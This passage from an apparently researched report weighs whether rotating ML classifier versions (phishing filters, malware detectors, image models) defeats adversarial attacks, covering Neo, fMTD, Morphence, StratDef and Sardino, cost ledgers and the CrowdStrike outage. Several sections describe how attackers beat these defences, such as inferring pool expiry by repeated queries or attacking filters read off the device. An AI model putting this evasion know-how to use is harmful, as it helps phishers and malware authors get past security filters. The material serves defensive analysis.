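On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, a typical attack built on one stolen version had a Δ of 1.62, meaning that the stolen version was about five times as confident in the wrong label as the new one. Ordinary pictures had a Δ below 0.5, or a ratio below about 1.6. With the cut-off set to block 5% of ordinary pictures, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks after a single theft on all four tasks the team tried.

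Shan and colleagues then let the attacker steal successive versions and use all of them together to build attacks. They counted the owner as recovered as long as no more than 20% of attacks succeeded. The table gives the average number of thefts from which the owner recovered with Neo, with ranges covering three attack methods.

| Task | Accuracy without Neo | Accuracy with Neo | Thefts survived | Best earlier method |
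|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 92.1% | 91.4% | 7.1–9.1 | 1.7 |
| Skin cancer (7 types) | 83.3% | 82.9% | 7.5–9.8 | 1.5 |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 99.5% | 99.3% | 7.9–10.9 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 78.5% | 77.9% | 7.5–9.7 | 1.4 |

The team adapted the earlier methods, which were designed for other purposes, such as training a group of models that don't share weaknesses. Its improved version of one method reached 1.8.

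These figures come with a high false-alarm rate of one in 20, and a browser that blocked that many ordinary pages would soon lose its users. With no false alarms, Neo withstood only about four thefts.

Shan and colleagues also tried seven attacks designed to beat Neo, for example by making inputs fit the stolen versions less closely or by trying to erase the added images from a stolen model. The most effective attack cut the count from 7.1 to 5.4 on CIFAR-10. Inputs that fitted less closely were harder to catch, but fewer of them fooled the new version.

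### What a collection of old versions is worth

Neo weakens as the attacker's collection grows, because an input that has to fool seven versions can't fit any one of them very closely. After seven thefts, the typical Δ on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.62 to 0.60, only just above the range for ordinary pictures, and the filter caught 81% of attacks. Neo also became slower, because it runs every input through every stolen version. On a powerful desktop graphics card, classifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 5 milliseconds at first and 35 after seven thefts. For ImageNet, the time rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds.

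Ding and colleagues, from the same group, extended Neo by choosing the added images carefully instead of at random and picking each new version from a pool of trained candidates. On CIFAR-10, an average of 19% of attacks carried over when the attacker had only one old version. But an attacker who combined seven old versions succeeded 75.2% of the time against the eighth. Adding Neo's filter cut that to 22.5%, slightly above the 20% that Shan and colleagues had allowed.

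In a related experiment, *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) gave customers different copies of a model. Attacks became more successful as the attacker gained access to more copies, but remained less successful than when every customer had the same copy. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023), a follow-up, calls this use of multiple copies collusion.

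Every rotation therefore adds another version to the attacker's collection. An attacker who has kept the last seven versions can build inputs that fool all of them before the eighth comes out. Frequent replacement may gradually raise the carry-over it is meant to reduce, unless the vendor deliberately makes its versions differ.

### Neo on a user's device

Neo depends on the attacker being unable to read the new version. Shan and colleagues assume the attacker can query it only a limited number of times. When the model runs on users' devices, the attacker receives the new version and its filter on the day of release and can attack both directly.

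The formula shows how easy this would be. Since p_j cannot exceed 1, the ratio p_j / p_new cannot exceed 1 / p_new. If the attacker uses the new version's weights to build an input that it labels wrongly with 99% confidence, the ratio is at most about 1.01, well within the range of ordinary pictures. The filter would miss this input because it looks for inputs fitted to old versions, and this one is fitted to the current version. White-box attacks often reach such confidence. More than 97% of the inputs built with one standard method reached full confidence on the models they were built for.

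Thefts also accumulate faster on devices, where every release counts as one, than on a server, where seven might take many years. A vendor that releases weekly would use up Neo's seven to eleven recoveries in about two or three months, even if it could somehow keep the newest version secret.

The filter contains all the earlier versions, so shipping it would give an attacker any they had missed with the next update. For a model the size of Chrome's screenshot classifier, about 3 megabytes, seven old versions would add about 21 megabytes to the download, and a cheap phone would run them more slowly than the graphics card used in the tests. Secure hardware could hide the new version, but every old model in the filter would then have to fit in the same small, slow memory.

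On a device, Neo would still block most old attacks reused unchanged, so c would fall almost to zero after the first replacement. The attacker would have to build new inputs, but for images that is the easy part of the attack.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to attack or extend Neo. The closest recent test is by Nasr and colleagues, who tried several ways of making a private version of Magika differ from the public one. One was similarity unpairing, a method from Hong and colleagues that trains two models to have different gradients. It helped until the attacker trained several models in the same way. The defence that Google deployed in Gmail scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the model. Against this defence, even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. But the team acknowledges that someone who could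 read the deployed model could still beat it. A vendor using this defence on phones would have to ship the key.

### What carry-over takes off the bill

Suppose a phisher has 100 pages that fool the old version of a filter, and each takes 10.7 minutes of computer time to rebuild. Rebuilding all of them would take about 18 hours. At the 0.39 carry-over rate from the Magika retrain, 39 pages would still fool the new version, and rebuilding the other 61 would take about 11 hours. At the 0.66 rate from Hong and colleagues' separately trained models, only 34 would need rebuilding, which would take about six hours. Renting an ordinary processor for a day probably costs a few dollars at most, so reusing the old pages saves a trivial amount of money in either case.

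The phisher may not need to rebuild any pages. They can run all 100 old ones through the new version on a laptop and use only the 39 that still work. But an attacker who needs a particular input to succeed, such as one specific banned image they want to upload, has to rebuild it if it no longer works.

Reusing old attacks saves more when each one takes human work. If a malware author spends two hours debugging each variant, and 39 out of 100 still work on the new version, the author saves 78 hours. A sticker that still works saves a trip to the road sign. These cases also have the least evidence about updates to real products. *More Is Never Less* (2026) runs a related experiment, attacking a malware detector after each monthly retrain, but it builds new attacks every month instead of reusing the old ones.

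For image attacks, carry-over matters mainly during the attack lag, the minutes or hours the attacker needs to extract the new version and rebuild the attack. Until then, the attacker can still earn money from the old inputs that work on the new version. A rotation with a carry-over of 0.39 cuts that income by about 60% during the lag, and a fine-tuned update may hardly cut it. Premise 1, that a new version spoils the old attacks, is therefore only partly true of a fresh retrain, and the vendor pays the full cost of retraining however many old attacks survive.

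## What does it cost to retrain, validate and ship a version?

For a model as small as Chrome's screenshot classifier, the training run is probably one of the cheapest parts of a new version. The vendor also has to label fresh examples, look for new mistakes, release the model in stages and fix whatever depended on the old one.

Before replacing a model for the first time, a vendor has to write training code, collect test sets and build a system for releasing models and withdrawing bad ones. These one-time costs matter when deciding whether to start rotating, but they don't make the next version more expensive, so the rotation cost, R, excludes them. Many vendors have already paid them, because phishing pages and malware keep changing and a detector that stays the same gradually gets worse. If a vendor already ships twelve versions a year for that reason, rotation adds only the cost of any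 extra versions.

### Fresh data and labels

Building a dataset from scratch can be slow and very expensive. Shan and colleagues mention a set of 10,015 skin lesion images that took 20 years to collect and a cancer genome project that has cost $500 million. But a vendor can reuse most of its old examples, so the recurring cost is for labelling new ones.

Researchers have studied this cost most closely in malware detection, where they retrain detectors every month on a fixed budget of hand-labelled samples. *ADAPT* (2025) allows 50 labels a month for Android malware, and *HYDRA* (2026) tries 50, 100, 200 and 400. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical analyst's output at about 80 samples a day, so these budgets come to between five hours and five days of labelling a month. The researchers chose these budgets to imitate realistic limits, and vendors may spend much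 more.

No vendor could label every new malware sample by hand. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) cites about 450,000 new samples a day, and one analyst would need more than 5,600 working days to review a single day's samples. The paper's labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file past many antivirus scanners. For one dataset, an app counted as malicious if at least ten scanners flagged it.

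Labels like these cost little, but scanners' verdicts change as more information about a file becomes available, so a vendor that wants reliable labels may have to wait for them. Amalapuram and colleagues, for example, wait for a fixed period before adding new samples to the store of examples that they reuse in later training.

### Compute and robustness training

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network to get scores, then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. If training a 3-megabyte model takes ten hours on a graphics processor rented at $3 an hour, it costs $30. Both figures are assumptions, but even $300 would be a small part of the total cost of retraining, validating and shipping the model.

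Adversarial training needs much more computing, because the vendor attacks its own half-trained model and trains it on the results. A common method is projected gradient descent, which builds up a change δ to an input x over K steps:

δ_k = clip(δ_{k−1} + η · sign(∇ₓ loss(x + δ_{k−1})))

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the model's loss, η is the step size, and clip keeps the total change within a small limit.

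Each step starts from the input that the last one produced, so each needs its own forward and backward run. After K of these, the vendor needs one more pair of runs to update the weights. A batch that used to take one pair now takes K + 1, so training against ten-step attacks multiplies the compute by about 11. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because the attack steps don't have to calculate changes to the weights.)

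The vendor can't reuse the attack inputs for the next version, because they depend on weights that change throughout training, so it pays the full multiplier for every version. The cost of training the small filter rises from $30 to $330. If an ordinary training run cost $1 million, adversarial training would add about $10 million. Shan and colleagues also list limited protection and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs as drawbacks, so a vendor may reasonably decide not to use adversarial training.

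### New mistakes behind the same average

A new version can be as accurate as the old one on average and still fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. Each such failure is a negative flip. A positive flip is a mistake that the new version corrects. If A is the share of test examples that a version gets right, and both kinds of flip are shares of the same examples, then:

A_new = A_old − negative flips + positive flips

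Suppose the old and new versions each detect 9,000 of 10,000 malicious apps. The new version may catch exactly the same apps, or it may miss 300 of them and catch 300 others. The detection rate is 90% either way, but in the second case 300 apps that the vendor had been blocking get through without their developers changing anything.

Ghiani and colleagues measured negative flips in Android malware detectors updated with three months of data at a time. When they trained their main detector only on the new data, about 3% of malware flipped at each update. The rate was about 6% for a simpler kind of detector. Keeping all the old training data cut the main detector's rate to 1.16% on one dataset and 0.54% on another. But antivirus companies may have billions of examples, which is too many to retrain on each time.

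Far fewer legitimate apps flipped, at most 0.23% when the team kept all the old data, but people install many more of them. If each phone has 100 apps, a rate of 0.23% means about one new false alarm for every four phones. A vendor would hope to find the mistakes on popular apps before release, which is one reason to spend money on validation.

The vendor can also train the new model to agree with the old one. Ghiani and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old model had classified correctly. This cut negative flips on malware by two-thirds on one dataset and 40% on the other, compared with training on new data alone. On the second dataset, the share of malware detected also fell, from 84.9% to 81.3%.

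This penalty keeps the new decision function close to the old one, which probably keeps more of the old attacks working too, a problem for a vendor that wants to spoil them. Warm starts, which begin training from last month's weights, have the same drawback. *HYDRA* uses warm starts for every method it compares because they adapt better to changing malware, but in the previous section's tests, attacks on fine-tuned image models carried over almost completely. The updates that are easiest to check may therefore be the least useful as rotations, and a vendor that retrains from scratch should expect to spend more on checking.

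To find negative flips, a vendor can run both versions on a large set of examples and have someone review the disagreements. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that image classifiers sometimes flip on inputs they were confident about, so checking only borderline cases isn't enough. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that would predict which of a language model's answers an update would break, and found none that worked universally.

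### CrowdStrike and the cost of skipping a stage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updates its on-device machine-learning models only through full software releases. It tests each release on its own machines, then sends it to early adopters and finally to everyone, though customers can choose to stay one or two releases behind. In 2024, CrowdStrike used a faster process for rules that detect new threats, checking them with an automated validator and sending them to customers without a staged release.

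At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update with two new rules, one of which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a rule format that had 21 fields when the software supplied only 20 values. Every earlier rule in this format accepted anything in the 21st field, as did every automated test, so the software had never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its data and crashed. The validator had missed the problem because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

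This update contained detection rules, not a machine-learning model, but a model update could fail the same way. CrowdStrike describes the rules as configuration data, not code. A model file is also data, and a new one can expose a hidden fault in the program that loads it. Earlier successes give only limited reassurance that the next update will be safe, since four previous rules in the same format had worked without trouble.

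The CrowdStrike outage disrupted a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, which together lost an estimated $5.4 billion, according to an insurer's report covered in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). In its accounts, CrowdStrike reports net costs of $60.1 million from the outage and related matters in the financial year ending January 2025, and $117.7 million in the next. A year and a half after the outage, it was still spending $16 million a quarter.

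CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of devices first, then to progressively larger ones. At each stage it waits to collect data, a period it calls "bake-in time".

Besides taking staff time, this caution weakens rotation as a defence. If the first group to receive a new version includes members of the public, an attacker can join it. Extraction and attack building can each take only minutes, so the attacker could have working attacks early in a week-long rollout, before most users have the new version. Vendors can avoid some of this risk by starting with employees' devices, though they have far fewer of those. Letting customers stay two releases behind also leaves the old attacks working on those customers' machines.

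### When other people have to approve or adapt

In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a model that doctors already use. According to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page, a 510(k), the usual application for a device similar to one already on the market, has cost $28,653 since October 2026. A 180-day supplement, one way of changing an approved high-risk device, costs $95,510, and a full premarket approval costs $636,732. Small businesses pay about a quarter of these amounts. A company that had to file a 510(k) for each monthly version would pay about $344,000 a year in fees, plus the cost of the evidence.

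The FDA has made repeated updates easier. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe in its original application the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and what effects they might have. If the FDA accepts this plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers.

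This makes regulatory review a one-off cost rather than a cost of each version, but the manufacturer still has to carry out the promised tests every time. Some changes will also fall outside the plan. The FDA's guidance sets out when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan for retraining on new scans might not cover Neo's technique of teaching each version a different set of irrelevant images.

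Frequent releases can also make a medical test set less reliable. If the manufacturer keeps choosing the versions that score best on the same images, the scores can start to overstate how well the model works on new patients. Replacing the test images could take years if they are as hard to collect as the skin lesion images.

Replacing a model can create work for other companies. Developers could specialise Apple's on-device language model for their own apps by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the model's own. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page says each adapter works with only one version of the model, and tells developers to train one for every version of the toolkit they support. Apple warned that adapters have "steep requirements to train (and re-train for OS updates)".

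Apple suggests training an adapter on 100 to 1,000 examples for a simple task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. A developer can reuse these examples for the next version, and a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory is enough for the training. But for each model version, the developer has to check again that the new adapter does its job and is safe, using automatic measures, human graders or a larger language model, and then host another file of about 160 megabytes.

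As an invented example, if 500 apps each needed two days of an engineer's time at $1,000 a day, one new base model would cost outside developers $1 million. Apple's own budget for the model would leave out any such cost. Apple has since ended support for adapters, as a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum, confirms, and its toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of its operating systems.

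### A ledger for the phishing filter

A filter like Chrome's needs neither medical approval nor adapters. The table below gives the estimated cost of one more version, assuming an analyst costs $600 a day and an engineer $1,000. Several quantities come from malware detection because comparable figures for phishing are lacking.

| Line | Work for one version | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels | 400 pages at 80 a day | $3,000 | Quantities sourced (*HYDRA*, Amalapuram and colleagues), pay assumed |
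| Compute | 10 processor-hours at $3 | $30 | Assumed |
| Robustness training | 10 times the compute again | $300 | Multiplier derived, the rest assumed |
| Validation | 346 negative flips to review, plus 5 engineer-days | $7,600 | Flip rates (Ghiani and colleagues) and review speed sourced, the rest assumed |
| Staged release | 2 engineer-days, spread over a week | $2,000 | Assumed |
| Rework | 1 engineer-day to reset thresholds and check the server | $1,000 | Assumed |
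| **Total** | | **$13,930** | |

Suppose both versions are run on 100,000 ordinary pages and 10,000 phishing pages. At the rates Ghiani and colleagues found when they kept all the old data, 230 ordinary pages and 116 phishing pages would flip. An analyst would need a little over four days to review these 346 flips.

Validation is the largest cost, at more than half the total, and would still be the largest if the engineering took one day instead of five. It would not be the largest if the labelling budget were much bigger. Ghiani and colleagues' main dataset has 6,250 apps for each three-month period, and labelling all of them by hand would cost about $47,000. A vendor that retrains only to spoil attacks can reuse its old labels and save the $3,000 labelling cost, which would raise validation to about 70% of the total.

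The table leaves out the risk of a disastrous release. CrowdStrike's incident had cost the company about $178 million by January 2026. If one release in 10,000 caused a failure that expensive, the average cost per release would be $17,800, more than all the other lines in the table combined. A faulty phishing filter is much less likely to stop a computer from starting, so the expected cost for a browser release is probably far smaller. But a vendor can't tell from a few dozen successful releases whether the chance of such a failure is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and it takes that risk again with every extra version.

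The total is well below the $100,000 in the earlier example, which would suit a vendor with a larger model or more people to satisfy, but it is still much more than the attacker pays. After a routine retrain, a phisher probably needs about an hour of attention to extract the model and a few dollars of computing to rebuild 100 pages. If that comes to $100, R is nearly 140 times X. Premise 3, that attacking a new version costs far less than producing it, therefore looks right for this filter.

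### What automation has cut

The clearest savings are in labelling. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways to reduce manual labelling. First, a program picks the samples whose labels would help most, such as those the detector is least sure about, and analysts label them. The team retrains the detector on these labels, and the detector then labels the remaining samples it is confident about. A second retrain uses both sets of labels. This reduced manual labelling by up to 90% on Windows and Android malware, with detection about as good as when people labelled everything.

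The ledger already includes that saving, because its 400-page budget assumes that the vendor labels only a small selection. Using fewer labels can worsen detection. Amalapuram and colleagues tested an earlier method on seven months of unseen Windows malware. Its average detection score fell from 0.795 with full labels to 0.613 with partial ones, while their own method scored 0.810 with partial labels. A detector that labels its own training data can also repeat its mistakes in each new version.

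There is less evidence on how much AI agents reduce engineering costs. They can write tests, compare versions, adjust thresholds and draft release notes, and Apple already suggests using a larger language model to grade adapters. If agents did three-quarters of the eight engineer-days in the ledger, the total would fall to about $7,900, or $4,900 with reused labels. The attacker's $100 would still be about a fiftieth of the lower total.

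Faster programming does little to shorten the rest of the process. CrowdStrike developed its check for mismatched fields on the day of the crash, without any reported help from AI agents, but the check went into use eight days later. Customers waited about three weeks for the general release of another fix. Agents might have shortened some of the testing, but an agent that writes both an update and its tests could easily build the same wrong assumption into both, as happened with the 21 fields.

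Field evidence takes time to collect, but less for a vendor with many users. If an update runs on n devices without a crash, the vendor can be about 95% confident that the true crash rate is below 3/n. To rule out a fault that affects one device in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 devices to run without a crash. That is 0.03% of a billion users, and enough of them may be online within an hour. A company with 10,000 customers can't get that evidence from them however long it waits, unless the fault can appear at any time, so that repeated use on the same device counts as a new test.

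Missed attacks take longer to show up than crashes. Users may complain at once about a false alarm, but a phishing page that gets past the filter looks like any other page until somebody reports it or loses money. Automation can collect those reports faster, but it can't make victims notice sooner. A vendor that ships every week may replace a version before finding out which attacks that version missed.

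## Can a defender change the model without a full retrain?

Training accounts for only $330 of the $13,930 in the phishing-filter ledger. A vendor of a small model therefore saves little by training less, unless the cheaper change also needs less checking. If a full training run costs $1 million, cutting that cost by three-quarters saves $750,000. Either way, the change is useful as a rotation only if it stops old attacks from working.

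### A new file with the same answers

The vendor's easiest option is to leave the decision function unchanged and encrypt the model file with a new key, obfuscate the surrounding code differently, or rearrange the weights.

Rearranging is possible because many different sets of weights give the same answers. A common kind of unit in a neural network multiplies its input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second weight. With weights of 2 and 3, an input of 1.5 becomes 3 and then 9. With weights of 20 and 0.3, it becomes 30 and then 9. A vendor can rescale every unit like this and shuffle the units within each layer to produce a file that looks very different but gives every input the same score.

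Carry-over is therefore 100%, apart from rounding. An attacker with the old copy doesn't have to extract the new one, because the old copy still predicts what the deployed model will do. To check whether an update has changed anything, the attacker can run a few hundred inputs through the app and compare the scores. Re-encryption on its own delays only attackers who haven't yet extracted any version. It may even help those who use Zhou and colleagues' attack on disguised weights.

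Re-encrypting the model is more useful when the weights change too. The attacker then needs the new file, and the old extraction script may not work on it. At the benchmark prices given earlier, that could add $10 to a few hundred dollars to X, and an hour or two to L.

Moving the threshold takes the vendor little effort and changes the model's decisions. The imitation Chase page that Liang and colleagues altered scored 0.2784, which passes at a threshold of 0.5 but would fail at 0.2. However, the phisher could bring the score down to about 0.10 by adding just one more term of about the same weight as the other six. The lower threshold would also give the vendor more false alarms.

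### fMTD: retraining on the device

A defender can make a larger change by altering the existing weights and then training the model briefly. Song and colleagues built their 2019 system, fMTD, to do this on the device, for example while an electric car charges overnight.

The car copies the manufacturer's model, adds random noise to every weight, and trains the noisy copy on stored examples until its accuracy stops improving. It does this 20 times to get 20 slightly different models, called forks. When the camera sees a road sign, the forks vote on what it is. If they disagree, the system treats the sign as a possible attack and can ask the driver.

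With a small amount of noise, each fork needed 11 or 12 passes over the training data, compared with 22 to 44 for a model trained from scratch, so 20 forks take as much training as five to ten full models. Making 20 forks for road signs took 45 minutes on a small computer designed for vehicles.

Song and colleagues first tested a single new model trained from scratch, and between 7% and 17% of the attacks built on the manufacturer's model also fooled it. With 20 forks and enough noise, the system gave the right answer on 98% of attacks for both road signs and CIFAR-10, the small object pictures used to test Neo. The forks did worse on handwritten digits, where 20 models trained from scratch stopped nearly all attacks.

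The strictest setting also raised false alarms on more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. For road signs, the setting that stopped nearly all attacks had the system ask the driver to identify one in 25 ordinary signs, which few drivers would put up with. The system also relies on having an expert to ask, and a phishing filter has none.

The attacks in these tests were also fairly weak because they changed each image as little as possible. Song and colleagues found that larger changes carried over more often, and the stronger attacks in Hong and colleagues' tests carried over far better.

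fMTD's designers assumed that an attacker could get the manufacturer's model and the training data, but not the forks. Whether this is realistic depends on whose device the attacker wants to fool. Someone trying to get a banned image past the filter on their own phone can read that phone's forks and attack them directly. Someone putting a sticker on a road sign wants to fool other people's cars, and reading the forks in their own car doesn't reveal the ones in those cars.

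Even so, the second attacker learns how the car makes its forks. They can run the same procedure on a desktop computer to make a hundred forks, then design a sticker that fools most of them. The published tests used only attacks built on the manufacturer's model, so they don't show how well fMTD would withstand this attack.

### Morphence: replacing a whole pool

*Morphence* (2021) and its successor *Morphence-2.0* also make noisy copies of a base model, but they replace the whole set (ten models in the tests) on a schedule. They retrain each copy on differently altered training images, for example rotated or shifted ones, and then give some of the copies adversarial training. *Morphence* lets the most confident model answer each query. *Morphence-2.0* first checks whether the input looks unusual, and if so sends it to the adversarially trained copies.

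A pool expires after 1,000 queries and a new one takes over. The system can prepare some pools in advance, but in the long run each pool has to last as long as the next one takes to make. If making a pool took 45 minutes and each query took a tenth of a second, a busy system could replace its pool only every 27,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, up to nine of the ten models had adversarial training, so replacing a pool could easily take more computing than an ordinary full retrain.

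*Morphence-2.0* directly tests carry-over. It used repeated queries to find inputs that fooled the first pool, then tried the same inputs on the next four. About 13% still worked on handwritten digits, compared with about 79% on CIFAR-10. The same rotation method can therefore work well for one task and poorly for another, so a vendor would have to measure carry-over on its own model before relying on the method.

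The attackers in these tests had either the base model or the ability to send queries, but none had the pool. A deployed phone needs new pools, and the two easiest ways to supply them both cause problems. If the vendor ships several pools in one update, the attacker can read them all at once and prepare attacks on next month's pool before it goes into use, which reduces the attack lag for that pool to zero. If the phone makes its own pools, it needs the training data and a lot of computing, as with fMTD.

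A vendor could avoid both problems by training several versions in one batch, keeping them on its own servers and releasing them one at a time. This spreads the cost of setting up the training and collecting the data across the versions. The vendor still has to validate and distribute every version, and the training data for the later ones will lack any phishing pages or malware that appeared after the batch was trained.

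### StratDef: choosing among different detectors

*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) trains a varied set of malware detectors, including decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, some of them hardened. It tests these candidates against simulated attacks and keeps those with the best balance of accuracy and false alarms. For each file, it then picks one of the remaining detectors at random, favouring the better ones.

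One way to set the odds is by rank. With five detectors, the best has rank 5 and the worst has rank 1. The chance of choosing a detector is its rank divided by the sum of the ranks, 15, so the best one handles a third of files.

StratDef switches randomly between models. It needs no new training between predictions and takes about as long as a single model to check a file. In the hardest test on Android malware, its accuracy reached 52.6%, compared with 7% for an ordinary neural network. But some single models with heavy adversarial training also exceeded 50% in that test, so most of the improvement may have come from using hardened models rather than from switching. StratDef can also use game theory to set each model's chance of being picked, but this sometimes led it to use only one model.

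StratDef switches among the same five detectors, which doesn't produce a new version. If it ran on a user's device, an attacker could read all five and the odds of using each. Malware that fools the three highest-ranked detectors would get past StratDef on 80% of infected machines. The attacker would then have to do more work only if the vendor replaced the detectors.

### Attacks on the moving targets

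In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) attacked four such systems: Morphence, their own StratDef, MTDeep, and DeepMTD, whose description matches fMTD. Their attackers could not read any of the models and did not know the target was moving.

In one attack, the attackers sent files to the detector, recorded its verdicts and used them to train four different kinds of substitute model. They altered malware until it fooled at least three of the substitutes, then tried it on the detector itself. The highest evasion rates were 96% on each of two Android datasets and 42% on a Windows dataset. Windows malware was harder to disguise because the attackers could add features to it but not remove any.

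They also tried altering malware one feature at a time and checking the verdict after each change. Most of the defences failed within 100 queries on Android and 150 on Windows, on average. (These attacks changed lists of features that describe programs. Turning the lists back into working malware would take more effort.)

Rashid and Such then submitted each successful sample 100 times. The samples worked every time against every system except StratDef. Against StratDef, samples from the substitute attack worked 95% of the time on one Android dataset, 65% on the other and 53% on Windows. DeepMTD hardly changed because it made new models only when idle, and MTDeep had ended up using a single model.

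Morphence did change its models, but an attacker could work out when. Rashid and Such sent the same file thousands of times, noted when the verdict changed, and inferred that the pool expired after about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knew this could finish an attack before the change. Rashid and Such recommend that a system change at random or by the clock, so that users' queries don't control the timing, and that designers assume attackers will discover the settings. If the system runs on a user's device, an attacker can read the settings in the code.

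They also recommend mixing different kinds of model, since StratDef and Morphence, the more varied systems, generally held up better. That advice still applies on a device, although an attacker who can read every model in the mix has a much easier job than the attackers in these tests.

Later work applies the idea to other settings. *SAGE* (2025) chooses a defence for each input to a network intrusion detector, much as StratDef chooses a model. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) adapts Morphence's method to detectors of false power-grid readings. In simulations, a pool of models alone caught up to 94.2% of attacks designed to fool the detector. When the grid operator also changed the electrical properties of some transmission lines, the system caught over 99% and needed fewer models.

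The second change works because attackers must learn the new line settings before they can produce believable false readings. Chen and colleagues cite earlier estimates that changing the settings every few hours gives attackers too little time to learn them. The vendor of an on-device model can also change what the model measures, such as the size of Chrome's screenshots, but the app contains the new settings, so attackers can look for them there.

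### Sardino: a new model for every camera frame

Song, Yan and colleagues, who also designed fMTD, sped up replacement in *Sardino* (2022) by training a network that turns random numbers into the weights of a working road-sign classifier. On the same small computer as before, this network produced 100 classifiers in about 10 milliseconds, whereas retraining had taken more than two minutes for each one. The system can therefore use a new set for every camera frame, and the car doesn't have to store any training data.

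Training rewards the generator for producing varied weights and uses a second network, trained to fool the generator's classifiers, as an opponent. With a false alarm rate of about 2% on ordinary signs, Sardino stopped between 88% and 98% of attacks built on a separately trained model, depending on the method. In the same tests, it did better than a set of classifiers trained one by one from scratch.

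Sardino is also the only one of these systems with reported results for an attacker who holds the exact models in use. That attacker succeeded 52% of the time when the false-alarm rate was 1.1%, and 37% of the time when it was 5.2%. An attacker who had only the generator, and built attacks on a set of classifiers made with it, succeeded much less often.

An attacker who has only the generator is roughly in the position of someone who buys a car to study and then attacks other people's cars. They can copy the generator from their own car but can't predict which random numbers another car will draw. This makes Sardino better suited to on-device use than Morphence or StratDef. Song and colleagues exclude attackers who have broken into the car they want to fool, arguing that such people could do worse things than fool its camera. That is reasonable for cars but not for a filter on the attacker's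 own phone, because the phone's owner could make the generator use the same random numbers every time and then attack a fixed set of models.

The generator also stays the same from frame to frame. An attacker with a copy can produce about 10,000 sample classifiers a second and look for a sticker that fools most of them. Sardino makes attacks harder to build, but if an attacker finds such a sticker, drawing new random numbers won't help much, and the vendor has to train a new generator.

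### The cheaper the change, the more survives

The table compares how well an old attack still works after each kind of change. The attacks and tasks differ between rows, so only large differences mean much.

| Change | Training needed | Old attacks that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encrypt or rearrange the weights | None | All |
| Fine-tune the old model | Part of a full run | Nearly all strong attacks (Hong and colleagues) |
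| Add noise and retrain a pool of ten | Ten shorter runs, most with adversarial training | 79% on CIFAR-10, 13% on digits (*Morphence-2.0*) |
| Train one new model from scratch | One full run | 7–17% of weak attacks (Song and colleagues), 39% for Magika (Nasr and colleagues), 66–74% of the effect of strong attacks (Hong and colleagues) |

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence. Hong and colleagues found that the same attacks kept far more of their effect on fine-tuned models than on separately trained ones. In *Morphence-2.0*, adding more noise to the weights generally made attacks less likely to transfer between models in a pool, but too much noise left models that retraining couldn't repair. fMTD's forks also let through more attacks than models trained from scratch. All three results support the trade-off between cost and similarity.

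Sardino is the main exception, because each of its models takes almost no computation to produce and they resisted attacks better than models trained from scratch. It achieves this by training a generator once to produce varied models. Neo, described earlier, also makes its versions differ, but it trains each one from scratch.

Versions that differ enough to stop old attacks also cost more to check, for the reasons given in the previous section.

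### A different model on each device

A vendor can give different users different models at the same time, instead of changing everyone's model over time. Song and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could make separate models for each product, but call this a weak defence if those models are never changed afterwards. They didn't test the idea.

Suppose a vendor divides its users evenly among M variants, and a share t of attacks built on one variant also works on another. An attacker who extracts one variant can fool all of its users and a share t of everyone else:

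reach = 1/M + (1 − 1/M) × t

The table uses the 39% carry-over from Magika and the 79% from *Morphence-2.0*. The vendor's cost is the ledger's $13,930 plus $2,930 for each extra variant, which covers training and reviewing new mistakes. The last column gives the average number of copies an attacker would have to extract to collect every variant, if each copy is equally likely to contain any of them.

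| Variants | Vendor's cost | Reach if t = 39% | Reach if t = 79% | Copies needed to collect all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,930 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | about $22,700 | 54% | 84% | 8 |
| 10 | about $40,300 | 45% | 81% | 29 |
| 100 | about $304,000 | 40% | 79% | 519 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Going from ten to 100 raises the cost more than sevenfold but cuts the attacker's reach only from 45% to 40% in the better case, because it can't fall below t however many variants there are. The cost would be lower if the variants shared many mistakes, since an analyst could review each shared mistake once, but such variants would probably share weaknesses too.

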